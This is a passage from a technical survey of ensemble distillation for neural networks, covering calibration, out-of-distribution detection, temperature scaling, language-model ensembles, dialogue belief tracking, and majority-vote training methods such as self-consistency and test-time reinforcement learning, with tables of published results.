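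| Distribution, extra images | 6.9% | 2.2% | 94.4% | 37.3% | 7.2% | 69.2% |

It's unclear why the extra images helped only on CIFAR-100. Similarity between the extra images and the ordinary ones can't be the whole explanation, because the CIFAR-10 experiment used the same two datasets with their roles reversed. Malinin and colleagues don't explain the difference for the mean-distilled student. Their histograms of total uncertainty also show that mean-distilled students were too certain about unfamiliar images in every case except CIFAR-100 with extra images, where the student closely matched the ensemble.

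For distribution distillation, the extra images raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 almost to the ensemble's level, but also raised the ECE from 1.0% to 2.2%. They had very little effect on TinyImageNet.

Extra training images can also teach a network to recognise one particular source of images. Malinin and colleagues trained a prior network on TinyImageNet, with a flat Dirichlet as the target for all CIFAR-10 images. It separated CIFAR-100 images from TinyImageNet with an AUROC of 100%, but its AUROC on LSUN was 63.7%, below the ordinary network's 67.5%. It had apparently learned to recognise images from the CIFAR datasets rather than unfamiliar images in general. A good AUROC on one unfamiliar dataset is therefore weak evidence that the network will do well on others, especially if the extra training images resemble that dataset.

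### Better results from mean distillation

Some studies found that mean distillation preserves uncertainty better. In *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, Englesson and Azizpour (2019) distilled ensembles of up to 15 ResNets. On CIFAR-10, their students came close to the ensembles in NLL and Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The students trained for 2,500 epochs, compared with 90 for Malinin's CIFAR-10 students.

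Englesson and Azizpour's results on unfamiliar images agree with those of Malinin and colleagues more than the latter suggested when they described the two as contrary. Englesson and Azizpour's basic student was also more confident than its ensemble on photographs of house numbers. To reduce this overconfidence, they had the ensemble label each augmented image instead of reusing its prediction for the original, and the student's uncertainty on house numbers increased noticeably. They showed the improvement only in histograms, without an AUROC, so it's hard to compare its size with the effect of Malinin's extra images.

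A larger student helped as well. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 15 networks had an NLL of 0.743, compared with 0.819 for a student with the members' architecture and 0.786 for one with 50% more layers. Correcting the ensemble's mistakes made much less difference. When the ensemble predicted the wrong class, Englesson and Azizpour mixed just enough of the correct label into the prediction to make the correct class the most probable. If the wrong class has a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.3, the label needs a weight slightly above 0.23. In one experiment on CIFAR-100, the correction changed the NLL from 0.922 to 0.920, which is less than the variation between runs.

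The best calibration results come from text. In *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction*, Reich, Mueller and Andrews (2020) trained models to recognise names in German text and to translate between English and German. For names, they measured calibration error on the most confident predictions of each type of name, because most words aren't names and would hide the differences. F1 combines the share of names found with the share of reported names that are correct. The name ensemble had nine members and the translation ensembles had seven.

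| | Single model | Ensemble | Student | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German names, F1 | 81.7 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 0.64 |
| German names, calibration error | 8.5% | 4.3% | 5.7% | 0.68 |
| English to German, BLEU | 27.1 | 28.7 | 28.3 | 0.78 |
| English to German, ECE | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.99 |
| German to English, BLEU | 30.6 | 32.7 | 31.8 | 0.59 |
| German to English, ECE | 4.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.00 |

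The translation students kept practically all of the calibration gain, but some of it may have come from label smoothing rather than distillation. Label smoothing moves a little of the probability from the correct word to all the others. Half the weight in the students' loss was on the correct words with label smoothing, while the single models in the table were trained without it. When Reich and colleagues trained single models with label smoothing, the ECE from German to English fell from 4.9% to 2.3%, about three quarters of the ensemble's gain. From English to German it fell only from 3.7% to 3.5%, so smoothing can't explain the result in that direction.

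Text may suit mean distillation better than images do because several next words are often reasonable. An ensemble then stays uncertain even on its training data, so its soft labels contain realistic levels of confidence, whereas an image ensemble can become nearly certain about every training photograph. None of these studies tested this explanation directly. Reich and colleagues tested only familiar kinds of text, so it remains open whether their students keep an ensemble's advantages on other text.

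### Familiar classes under changed conditions

Mean distillation also worked well on corrupted ImageNet images. In the experiment by Ryabinin and colleagues described earlier, the mean-distilled student retained 0.81 of the ensemble's improvement in ECE on these images, and the distribution-distilled student retained 0.97. Even 0.81 is much more than the mean-distilled VGG-16 retained on clean CIFAR-100 images, so copying the ensemble's average prediction does not always lead to poor calibration.

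Natural changes in the data gave less encouraging results. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained ResNet-18s on part of the variety within each class and tested them on the rest. For one task, they trained networks to classify faces as male or female using images of people aged 18 to 59, then tested them on younger and older people. Among predictions with at least 99% confidence, a network was 12 times more likely to be wrong about the new age groups than about the familiar ages. The other tasks used new breeds of cats and dogs, or new kinds of mammals, birds, fish, and reptiles and amphibians.

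The table shows ECE on the new images. "Rescaled" means Li and Hoiem corrected the confidence by temperature scaling, using familiar images. They also rescaled students when this lowered their confidence. One type of student also learned from the ensemble's predictions for unlabelled images from another dataset. The student figures are calculated from rounded percentage reductions.

| | Faces | Cats and dogs | Animal groups |
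|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 10.9% | 7.8% | 18.7% |
| Single network, rescaled | 8.7% | 6.0% | 11.8% |
| Student | 8.6% | 5.8% | 10.3% |
| Student, extra images | 7.5% | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| Ensemble of ten, rescaled | 7.7% | 4.2% | 8.0% |

The students kept more than half of the ensemble's gain over the uncorrected network in all three tasks. But the ordinary student was only slightly better than the rescaled single network on faces and pets. On familiar images, the rescaled network had a lower ECE than the students in all three tasks. The extra images helped on new images but didn't change the ranking on familiar ones.

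The students were also no more accurate than the single network on the new images. The ordinary student made 7% more mistakes than the single network on faces, 4% more on pets, and about as many on animal groups. The ensemble made 8% fewer mistakes than the single network on pets and 6% fewer on animal groups, but did no better on faces. A student can therefore be better calibrated under changed conditions without being right more often.

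### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling, the rescaling used in earlier sections, divides a trained network's logits by the temperature T that gives the lowest NLL on a separate validation set. It takes almost no computation, but because it never changes the predicted class, it can't recover accuracy that distillation lost.

It can remove much of the calibration error on familiar data, as it did for the ordinary CIFAR-100 network of Nam and colleagues. It would probably do much the same for a student with an ECE of 8.2%, if the student is overconfident on most images.

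In Reich and colleagues' results for German names, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error from 8.5% to 4.1% for the single model and from 4.3% to 3.4% for the ensemble, so the gap shrank from 4.2 points to 0.7. They conclude that a rescaled single model doesn't surpass the ensemble's calibration, but by this measure the rescaled model was slightly better than the unscaled ensemble. A new student trained on the rescaled ensemble's predictions had a calibration error of 3.6% and an F1 of 84.3, compared with 82.9 for the earlier student. Scaling the student itself couldn't have raised its F1, so the improvement must come from the different soft labels or from chance.

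Li and Hoiem found that temperature scaling had little effect on their students, likely because training on soft labels had already made them less confident. When the best temperature was below 1, they did not scale the student, because lowering the temperature made it more overconfident on new images.

A single temperature chosen on familiar images is usually too low for new ones. For Li and Hoiem's animal groups, temperature scaling reduced the single network's ECE from 4.8% to 1.2% on familiar images, but only from 18.7% to 11.8% on new ones. They tried giving each input its own temperature, T₀ + T₁ · novelty, where novelty is a separate detector's measure of how unusual the input is. This didn't help, because the validation set contained too few unusual images to show that T₁ should be above zero.

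The method worked on faces when the researchers included new images, which would normally be held out, in the fitting. Its NLL was 0.297, compared with 0.328 for ordinary temperature scaling and 0.313 for a rescaled ensemble tuned on the same data. The researchers therefore recommend collecting a small validation set from a different source than the training data.

Dividing the logits by T has an unpredictable effect on OOD detection because it can change which of two images has the higher uncertainty. For example, a network with 31 classes might give one image probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two classes and practically zero for the rest, and give a second image 0.7 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other 30. At T = 2, the highest probabilities become about 0.55 and 0.22, so the first image now has the more confident prediction. AUROC can therefore rise or fall. With only two classes,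 the order never changes, so AUROC stays the same.

Temperature scaling also can't recover the split into data and knowledge uncertainty from a mean-distilled student. A Dirichlet student has this split, but scaling changes it. For example, dividing the logits by 2 changes parameters of (50, 40, 10) to about (7.1, 6.3, 3.2). This flattens the average prediction as intended, but it also lowers the concentration from 100 to 16.6, which implies more disagreement among the imagined members. Correcting only the average requires rescaling the three new parameters so that they again sum to 100.

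### Would a larger network do as well?

The comparisons so far set an ensemble against a single network the size of one member. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that a larger single network can provide the same robustness and uncertainty. They agree that an ensemble beats its own members, but question whether the members' disagreement adds anything that a better single network lacks.

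To test this, they split uncertainty with a quadratic measure instead of entropy, U(p) = 1 − Σ_c p(c)²:

U(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ U(pₘ) + variance of the members' predictions

The two members of ensemble B in the first section predicted (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99). By this measure, the ensemble's total uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.48 comes from disagreement between the members and 0.02 from the uncertainty in their individual predictions.

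Abe and colleagues compared ordinary test images with images of the same classes from other sources. Ensemble members disagreed more on the images from other sources, but each member was also less certain about them. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same regardless of source. So disagreement gave little information about the change of source beyond what the members' own uncertainty gave.

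They then checked whether ensembles are unusually accurate on changed data. Across 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, accuracy on the original test set largely predicted accuracy on a new one. Ensembles followed the same trend, with coefficients within 1% of those for single networks. The same held for NLL and Brier score. For calibration, they used a squared version of the error, because a network's ECE on the original images only weakly predicted its ECE on the new ones.

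In one comparison, an ensemble of four ResNet-18s and a single wider ResNet both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected version of the test set. Their improvements over a single ResNet-18 were also mostly on the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

These tests used images that still belonged to the networks' classes, so they don't show whether disagreement helps to detect foreign inputs. Some additional results from Malinin and colleagues do bear on this. They compared VGG-16s with wide ResNets on CIFAR-100, using TinyImageNet as the foreign dataset:

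| | Error | ECE | AUROC, total | AUROC, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single VGG-16 | 30.4% | 9.3% | 70.5% | – |
| Ensemble of VGG-16s | 26.3% | 1.2% | 76.6% | 81.7% |
| Single wide ResNet | 18.8% | 4.6% | 83.9% | – |
| Ensemble of wide ResNets | 15.6% | 3.8% | 87.0% | 81.8% |

One wide ResNet was more accurate than the VGG-16 ensemble and better at detecting unfamiliar images. Only its expected calibration error (ECE) was worse, and temperature scaling might correct much of that. The two architectures differ in more than size, so this doesn't prove that a larger VGG-16 would have done as well as the ResNet. Knowledge uncertainty was the better score for detecting unfamiliar images with the VGG-16 ensemble but the worse one with the ResNet ensemble, which weakens the case for training students to reproduce it.

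Abe and colleagues also argue that an ensemble's members should not count as true samples from a Bayesian posterior, because exact Bayesian inference would give more disagreement on unfamiliar data. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) argues that ensembles do average exactly over a Bayesian posterior, but one whose prior was learned from the data. This interpretation changes what the average means, but it doesn't contradict the measurements of accuracy and disagreement.

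More practically, a suitable larger network isn't always available. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembling is a simple and reliable way to improve a network, and that training one network to match an ensemble can be difficult. A larger network also can't be the final model when that model has to be small, but it could replace the ensemble as the teacher. That would mean training only one large network before distilling it.

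## Distilling ensembles of language models

A language model is a classifier that runs once for every token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole text y with T tokens is the product of these predictions:

p(y) = Πₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The most direct way to distil an ensemble of language models is to apply mean distillation at every position in an existing text, treating each possible token as a class. The teacher can also generate the transfer set itself, since language models can write new text.

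Kim and Rush introduced sequence-level distillation for translation in 2016. Their teacher translated the training set's source sentences, and the student trained on these translations as if they were the correct ones. Freitag and colleagues applied the method to ensembles in 2017, training a single network on an ensemble's translations. The method avoids storing tens of thousands of probabilities for every position, and it works with existing training code unchanged.

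Kim and Rush trained the student on the most probable translation that the teacher's search found, which discards the teacher's uncertainty. If the teacher gives one translation a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, the student is trained only on the first and learns to give it a probability of 1. Sampling translations in proportion to their probabilities avoids this. Each sampled token is a random draw from the teacher's soft label for that position, so training on it gives the same gradient on average as training on the full soft label. The gradient is noisier, however, so the student needs more text.

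### One member per text or an average at every token

An ensemble can generate a text either by averaging its members' predictions before choosing each token or by picking one member at random to generate the whole text. The two methods give different distributions over texts.

Suppose two ensemble members write a two-word phrase. Member 1 usually uses British spelling. It assigns probability 0.9 to "grey" and 0.1 to "gray", then 0.9 to "colour" and 0.1 to "color", regardless of the first word. Member 2 has these probabilities reversed.

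| Phrase | Member 1 | Member 2 | One member writes both words | Average at every word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey colour | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| grey color | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| gray colour | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| gray color | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |

If either member writes both words alone, the spelling is consistent 82% of the time. If the ensemble averages the members' probabilities at every word, each spelling has a probability of 0.5 at each position, so the phrase is consistent only half the time.

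A student that learns perfectly from phrases by single members has to work out which member is probably writing. After the first word, its prediction for the second is a weighted average:

p(y₂ | y₁) = Σₘ wₘ pₘ(y₂ | y₁), where wₘ = pₘ(y₁) / Σₖ pₖ(y₁)

After "grey", the weights are 0.9 for member 1 and 0.1 for member 2, so "colour" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A student distilled from the averaged model assigns it 0.5.

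Picking a new member at random for every token gives the same output distribution as averaging the members' probabilities, as Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*. If each of M members has a 1/M chance of being picked, and member m gives token c probability pₘ(c), then c appears with the average probability, (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c). Only one member has to generate each token, although it must first process the tokens added since it was last picked. In their tests this was 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than running all the members. This method would reduce the computation needed to generate a transfer set from averaged probabilities, but it doesn't work for averaged logits.

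### Eight members and 200 million tokens

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of generated text in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. The computation developers use to train language models grows about fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by about 3%. They therefore asked how good a model one can train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computation. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, tiny by current standards, and models with 300 million parameters.

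A model trained repeatedly on so little text eventually overfits. Training the best single model at this size took 16 passes over the data and a weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small) 16 times the usual value. Its loss on new text, the average negative log-likelihood per token, was 3.57.

Kim and colleagues trained the ensemble members for twice as many passes over the data with half the weight decay, which raised the loss of a single member to 3.71 but lowered the loss of a large ensemble. Averaging the logits of eight such members gave a loss of 3.32. They then trained a single model, the same size as one member, on a mixture of the original text and text that the ensemble had generated without a prompt.

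| | Loss |
|---|---|
| One ensemble member | 3.71 |
| Best single model | 3.57 |
| Estimated limit for ever larger single models | 3.43 |
| Student of one member | 3.43 |
| Student of eight members | 3.36 |
| Ensemble of eight | 3.32 |

The student distilled from eight members kept 0.21 of the 0.25 reduction in loss that the ensemble had gained over the best single model, or 83% by the paper's calculation. A loss reduction of 0.21 means that the model gives the correct next token about 23% more probability, as a geometric mean. The retained fraction is high for a measure that depends on the probabilities themselves, and well above the 57% that Korattikara's student kept.

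The advantage also appeared on three sets of multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics. Average accuracy was 58.5% for a single member, 60.5% for a student distilled from one member, 62.2% for a student distilled from eight and 63.0% for an ensemble of five. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so the student distilled from eight could be as accurate as the ensemble of five.

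Abe and colleagues asked whether a larger single network could replace an ensemble, and in this setting it apparently could not. The curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters levels off at 3.43, and both the ensemble and its much smaller student did better. That limit is extrapolated from four model sizes, though it varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

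Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) found something similar in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*. With 100 million tokens, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 lower than one model of twice the width that used the same amount of training computation. For a simplified model with squared error, they split the loss of an ensemble of E members into two parts:

loss = shared error + (one member's error − shared error) / E

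The shared error is the average product of two members' errors on the same input, and adding members doesn't reduce it. The analysis assumes as many parameters as training examples and no label noise. Under these assumptions, repeated training makes only the other part of the error, which adding members does reduce, grow without limit. An ensemble can therefore train for longer than a single model before overfitting outweighs the benefit. This is consistent with the eight-member ensemble working best when its members were trained for extra passes.

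Averaging the members' weights could not replace distillation when the members came from separate training runs. Models that Kim and colleagues made this way scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions. When the members had all started from the same trained model and continued training on mathematical text, the model with averaged weights did slightly better than the ensemble, as one would expect if the members' weights were still compatible.

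### Better students from individual members

The student did better when individual members generated the text than when the averaged model did. Kim and colleagues mention this without giving the size of the difference or an explanation. Using individual members is convenient because only one has to run for each text. The result is surprising, though, because a student that learned the members' texts perfectly would be a poor model.

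As in the two-word example, the perfect student would give a whole text the average of the probabilities the members give it, which can't exceed the highest of them. The student's loss on any text would therefore be at least as high as the best member's. All the members trained on the same data with the same settings, so the best member's loss is unlikely to be far below 3.71. The averaged model reaches 3.32 only because it combines the members' predictions again at every token.

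The real student reached 3.36, so it can't have learned the members' texts perfectly. That would have required it to contain all eight members and identify from the first few sentences which one generated the text. A network the size of one member probably learns what their texts have in common, which may be closer to an average of the members' predictions at every token. The student also trained on one batch of the original text for every nine batches of generated text.

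The experiments with a single teacher show how much the original text matters. A student trained on equal parts of original and generated text had a loss of 3.44, much lower than its teacher's 3.71. A student trained on the same total number of tokens, all from generated text, had a loss of 4.07. Kim and colleagues point out that even a perfect copy of the teacher would only have matched the teacher's loss.

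They suggest, following the multi-view theory, that a self-distilled student combines its teacher's features with its own. The generated text may also prevent overfitting. The students worked best with the usual weight decay, which suggests they no longer needed the very strong penalty that the best single model required.

The student distilled from one member achieved 56% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling from all eight members lowered the loss by a further 0.07, several times the run-to-run standard deviation of about 0.008 for ordinary models. Some of that improvement could come from longer training, since the student of eight members trained on 33.4 billion tokens and the student of one on 13.4 billion. But Kim and colleagues tuned the mixture of training data separately for each student, and the best mixture contained more generated text when it came from eight members, presumably because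 their texts were more varied.

An important assumption here is that computation is unlimited. The best single model processed about 3.3 billion tokens during training, a tenth as many as the student distilled from the eight-member ensemble. The eight members together processed about 53 billion, and then had to generate the transfer set. Collecting more text, where possible, would usually cost less.

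### Fifty noisy copies of one model

Gan and Isola (2026) built an ensemble without separate training runs in *Neural Thickets*. They took a trained language model, made thousands of copies with small random changes to all the weights, scored each copy on a small training set, and kept the best 50. The ensemble's answer to a question is the most common final answer among the 50.

For distillation, the 50 copies wrote 25,000 solutions to 500 training questions. Gan and Isola kept only hard questions, on which more than half of eight trial answers were wrong, and trained the original model for two passes on the reasoning and final answers. Each solution came from one copy, so the training text again came from individual members rather than an average. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

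| | Original model | Ensemble of 50 | Student | Retained fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 58.8% | 76.4% | 74.9% | 0.91 |
| 3 billion parameters | 79.8% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 0.62 |

The test has 1,319 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one point. Both students clearly improved on the original model, but the difference between the two retained fractions is less certain because the larger model's ensemble gained only 7.3 points. Distillation took about 2% as much computation as finding the 50 copies.

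What the students learned is less clear. Some of the gain comes from writing answers in the required form. For the larger model, an ensemble of 50 scored 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in a format the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56%, compared with 79.8% in the table. The checker must therefore have been stricter than the one used for the table, so these shares can't be applied directly to the results there.

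A single model can learn an answer format from a few hundred examples without an ensemble. Training the original model on solutions from one good copy, or on its own solutions, would show how much the other 49 copies contribute. This comparison seems essential given the previous experiment's result for one teacher. Without it, the 0.91 is best read as an upper limit on what the student gained from the ensemble.

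Ensemble members can also specialise in different tasks. In *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026) combined ten versions of Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each version, or expert, had its own small set of additional weights, trained on a different group of tasks. The researchers learned how much each expert's prediction should count, then distilled this weighted ensemble into one new set of additional weights.

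The student did slightly better on 256 tasks than a plain average of the ten experts. Lotfi and colleagues also found that averaging probabilities consistently worked better than averaging logits. This makes sense for specialists, which may give the right token a tiny probability on an unfamiliar task.

### Students above and below their ensemble

In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) report results that differ from the pattern one might expect, in which a student scores between an ordinary model and the ensemble. They trained small language models from scratch on 10 million or 37 million words from one of two sources, the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or a mixture of dialogue, simple encyclopaedia articles and speech to children.

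The student had 58 million parameters and learned from two teachers of different designs, one with 360 million parameters and the other with 705 million. It trained on the original text, with half the loss weight on predicting the correct next token and half on matching the teachers' averaged logits at a temperature of 2.

The surprising results are for entity tracking. In this test, a text describes objects moving between boxes, and the model has to pick the continuation that correctly describes the result. Guessing gives 20% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the models trained on the encyclopaedia.

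| | 10 million words | 10 million words, second seed | 37 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student without distillation | 26.1% | – | 22.2% |
| Ensemble of two teachers | 25.2% | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| Distilled student | 37.1% | 35.6% | 21.8% |

With 10 million words, the distilled student was 12 points better than its ensemble for one random seed and 6 points better for the other. It was also 6 points better with a different pair of teachers. With 37 million words, it was 2 points worse.

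The evidence for the student's lead at 10 million words is stronger than the evidence for its deficit at 37 million. The lead held in every comparison. The deficit was measured with only one seed, and the ensemble's score at the smaller budget changed by 4 points between seeds. The deficit grew to 5 points when the models could read longer passages, but they had trained only on short ones. It is safer to conclude that the student's large advantage disappeared than that it became worse than its teachers.

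Vaira and colleagues conclude that the student did not simply inherit the ensemble's predictions, because a direct test of the ensemble showed that averaging two mediocre teachers had not produced a good one for the student to copy. With the other source of text, distillation at 10 million words instead lowered the student's score from 23.1% to 14.8%, which is worse than guessing.

Part of the explanation may be that the transfer set contains ordinary prose and the test does not. Soft labels on encyclopaedia articles teach the student what to predict in such articles, but they do not determine what it will predict in an artificial story about boxes. Matching an image ensemble on its training photographs has the same limitation. A small change in training can therefore raise or lower the score a lot. On a standard grammar test, which is probably closer to the models' training text, distillation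 improved accuracy by 1.3 to 1.9 points for both sources and both amounts of text.

Kim and colleagues found that their student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage on new text from the same source as the training data. The student would not necessarily keep 83% of the ensemble's advantage on each separate skill.

### Uncertainty in a dialogue system

None of these experiments measured whether the student can predict when the members of its ensemble would disagree. The best practical test comes from a system that helps people book hotels and restaurants. After each message, a tracker estimates what the user wants, such as a price range or part of town, and a second component uses the estimate to decide what to say or ask next.

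In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy Performance*, van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) trained ten belief trackers on random subsets of the data. They distilled the ensemble into one student with mean distillation and another with distribution distillation, using the proxy loss from Ryabinin and colleagues. The tracker's input is a conversation, but the task is still ordinary classification because the tracker chooses from a list of possible values for each preference. An answer counts as accurate only if every preference is right.

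| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single tracker | 51.1% | 15.1% |
| Ensemble of ten | 52.0% | 6.8% |
| Mean distillation | 52.3% | 7.5% |
| Distribution distillation | 51.2% | 7.1% |

Both students kept more than 90% of the ensemble's improvement in calibration. The accuracy gain was too small to support firm conclusions. The ensemble took 768 milliseconds to process each message, compared with 78 for a single tracker, a difference that matters in a live conversation.

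The researchers then passed the tracker's uncertainty to the component that chooses replies and asked 380 people to try the systems. Each person tried two versions that used the same tracker, one with the uncertainty information and one without.

| Share of successful dialogues | Without uncertainty | With uncertainty | Information added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tracker | 49.0% | 67.1% | confidence |
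| Mean distillation | 64.1% | 68.3% | confidence and total uncertainty |
| Distribution distillation | 66.3% | 71.6% | confidence and knowledge uncertainty |

Uncertainty information helped every tracker and helped the single tracker most. Van Niekerk and colleagues attribute the best result to knowledge uncertainty, which only the distribution-distilled student can provide. This is possible, but the trial doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge uncertainty, because nobody tested that student with total uncertainty instead. With about 550 dialogues per system, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points.

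In tests with a simulated user, the distribution-distilled student's success rate was 85.2% with knowledge uncertainty and 84.8% with total uncertainty, while the mean-distilled student reached 86.8% with total uncertainty. The case for passing on some measure of uncertainty is therefore much stronger than the case for separating its two parts.

### Uncertainty over a whole text

When a model writes sentences instead of choosing from a list, one needs a single uncertainty score for many tokens. A simple method is to calculate the uncertainty at each position as for any classifier and average it over the text:

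knowledge uncertainty per token = (1/T) Σₜ [H(p̄ₜ) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ,ₜ)]

Here pₘ,ₜ is member m's prediction at position t, given the tokens before it, and p̄ₜ is the members' average. Dividing by T keeps long sentences from looking uncertain just because they are long. A student trained with distribution distillation outputs one Dirichlet at every position and gives the same quantity in one pass. Ryabinin and colleagues used their translation student's knowledge uncertainty to detect shuffled English.

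The average works as a score for ranking texts, but it doesn't measure how much information the whole text gives about which member wrote it. In the two-word example, each position has a total uncertainty of 0.693 nats and a data uncertainty of 0.325, which leaves 0.368 for knowledge uncertainty. The knowledge uncertainty over both positions sums to 0.736, which is more than ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the most one could learn about which of two members is writing.

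The exact value comes from treating the four phrases as four classes. The mixture of the two members has an entropy of 1.165 nats and each member has 0.650, so the knowledge uncertainty of the phrase is 0.514. The first word accounts for 0.368 and the second for 0.146, because most of what can be learned from "colour" is already clear from "grey". Adding up values computed separately at each position counts the same disagreement twice, and in a text of a thousand words it may count it many times.

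A student with a separate Dirichlet at each position can't correct for this. It can represent the members' disagreement about each word, but not that the same member tends to write both "grey" and "colour". Image students that describe each photograph separately have the same limitation. A student that kept a random vector fixed throughout a text, as Park and Lee do across inputs, could in principle represent the connection between the word choices.

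*Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (Fathullah and colleagues, 2023) addresses a different problem, the size of the vocabulary. The student models the ensemble members' logits instead of their probabilities, much as Lindqvist and colleagues did for images.

A student trained on whole texts, each generated by a single member, retains some information about how the members disagree, even without a special output for it. In the example, its probability for "colour" is 0.5 before it has seen the first word and 0.82 after "grey", and this change comes entirely from the difference between the members. But in real text, words also depend on each other in ways the members agree on. Every member gives "York" a high probability after "New", for instance, so a change in the student's predictions doesn't by itself show that the members disagree.

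## Training one model to give its own majority answer

A single language model can supply all the votes of an ensemble, because it writes a different solution each time it samples an answer to the same question. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues turned this into a method called self-consistency in 2022. One samples N solutions, extracts the final answer aᵢ from each, and returns the most frequent one, the majority answer:

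â = argmax_a Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a]

The majority answer is the one that the most samples give, even if half or fewer of them give it. Its vote share is the fraction of samples that give it.

These samples all come from the same weights, unlike the answers of the separately trained models in the previous section. Averaging many of them only recovers the model's own output distribution, so mean distillation would give the model nothing new to learn. Voting helps because it keeps the most frequent answer and discards the rest. Training the model on its majority answers can give a single sample this benefit, but the trained model then loses the information in the discarded answers.

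### Earlier students of a vote

Training a student on votes is older than self-consistency. Papernot and colleagues used it to protect privacy in PATE (2017). They split a sensitive dataset into separate parts and trained one teacher on each. For every unlabelled public input, they counted the teachers' votes, added random noise to the counts, and gave the student only the winning class. One person's record can influence only one teacher, and the noise hides the effect of a single vote. They deliberately discarded the exact counts, which could have revealed something about the private data.

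Huang and colleagues applied voting to the reasoning of language models in 2022. They sampled several solutions to each question, kept those that reached the majority answer, and fine-tuned the model on their text. This method requires questions but not their correct answers.

### Three questions

A small example shows what such training can gain and lose. Suppose a model answers three questions with these probabilities:

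| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Most common wrong answer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Result of a large vote | correct | correct | wrong |
| Vote share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| At least one correct answer in eight samples | 99.9% | 98.3% | 94.2% |

One sample is right 43% of the time on average, and a large vote is right on two questions out of three, or 67%. A student that copies the vote perfectly also scores 67% with only one sample.

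On question 3, however, the student always gives the wrong answer, whereas the original model had a 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 94% chance of giving the correct answer at least once in eight samples. This loss matters when answers can be checked, for example by running a program, because one correct sample is then enough. Averaged over the three questions, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples falls from 97% to 67%.

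Every vote share also becomes 1, so the student's samples always agree, although a third of its answers are wrong. The original shares of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 showed that the model was unsure about all three questions, though not that question 3 was the one with the wrong majority.

A real vote uses a limited number of samples, which adds a second source of error. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a question with two possible answers. If the correct one has probability ρ, the chance that a vote of m samples misses the more probable answer is at most:

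exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²)

If each sample is correct with probability ρ = 0.6, a majority vote of nine samples is wrong 27% of the time and a vote of 65 samples about 5% of the time. With ρ = 0.4, the same votes are wrong 73% and 95% of the time. Taking more samples therefore makes the training label more stable, but it can't correct a wrong majority.

### Rewarding agreement

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a reward. For mathematics problems, the reward normally depends on whether the output matches the correct answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, April 2025) replaced the correct answer with the model's own majority answer. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers.

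In each round, the model writes 64 solutions to a question. Those that end in the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. A standard algorithm called GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the solutions. It compares each reward with the group's average, which is roughly the vote share. If the share is 0.25, solutions with the majority answer score 0.75 above the average and become more probable, while the others score 0.25 below it and become less probable. Once all the solutions agree, every reward equals the average and the question has no further effect on the weights. Each round has a new vote, so a question's majority answer can change during training.

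The table shows single-sample accuracy before and after training on each test set. The first three sets contain mathematics problems, and GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
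| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
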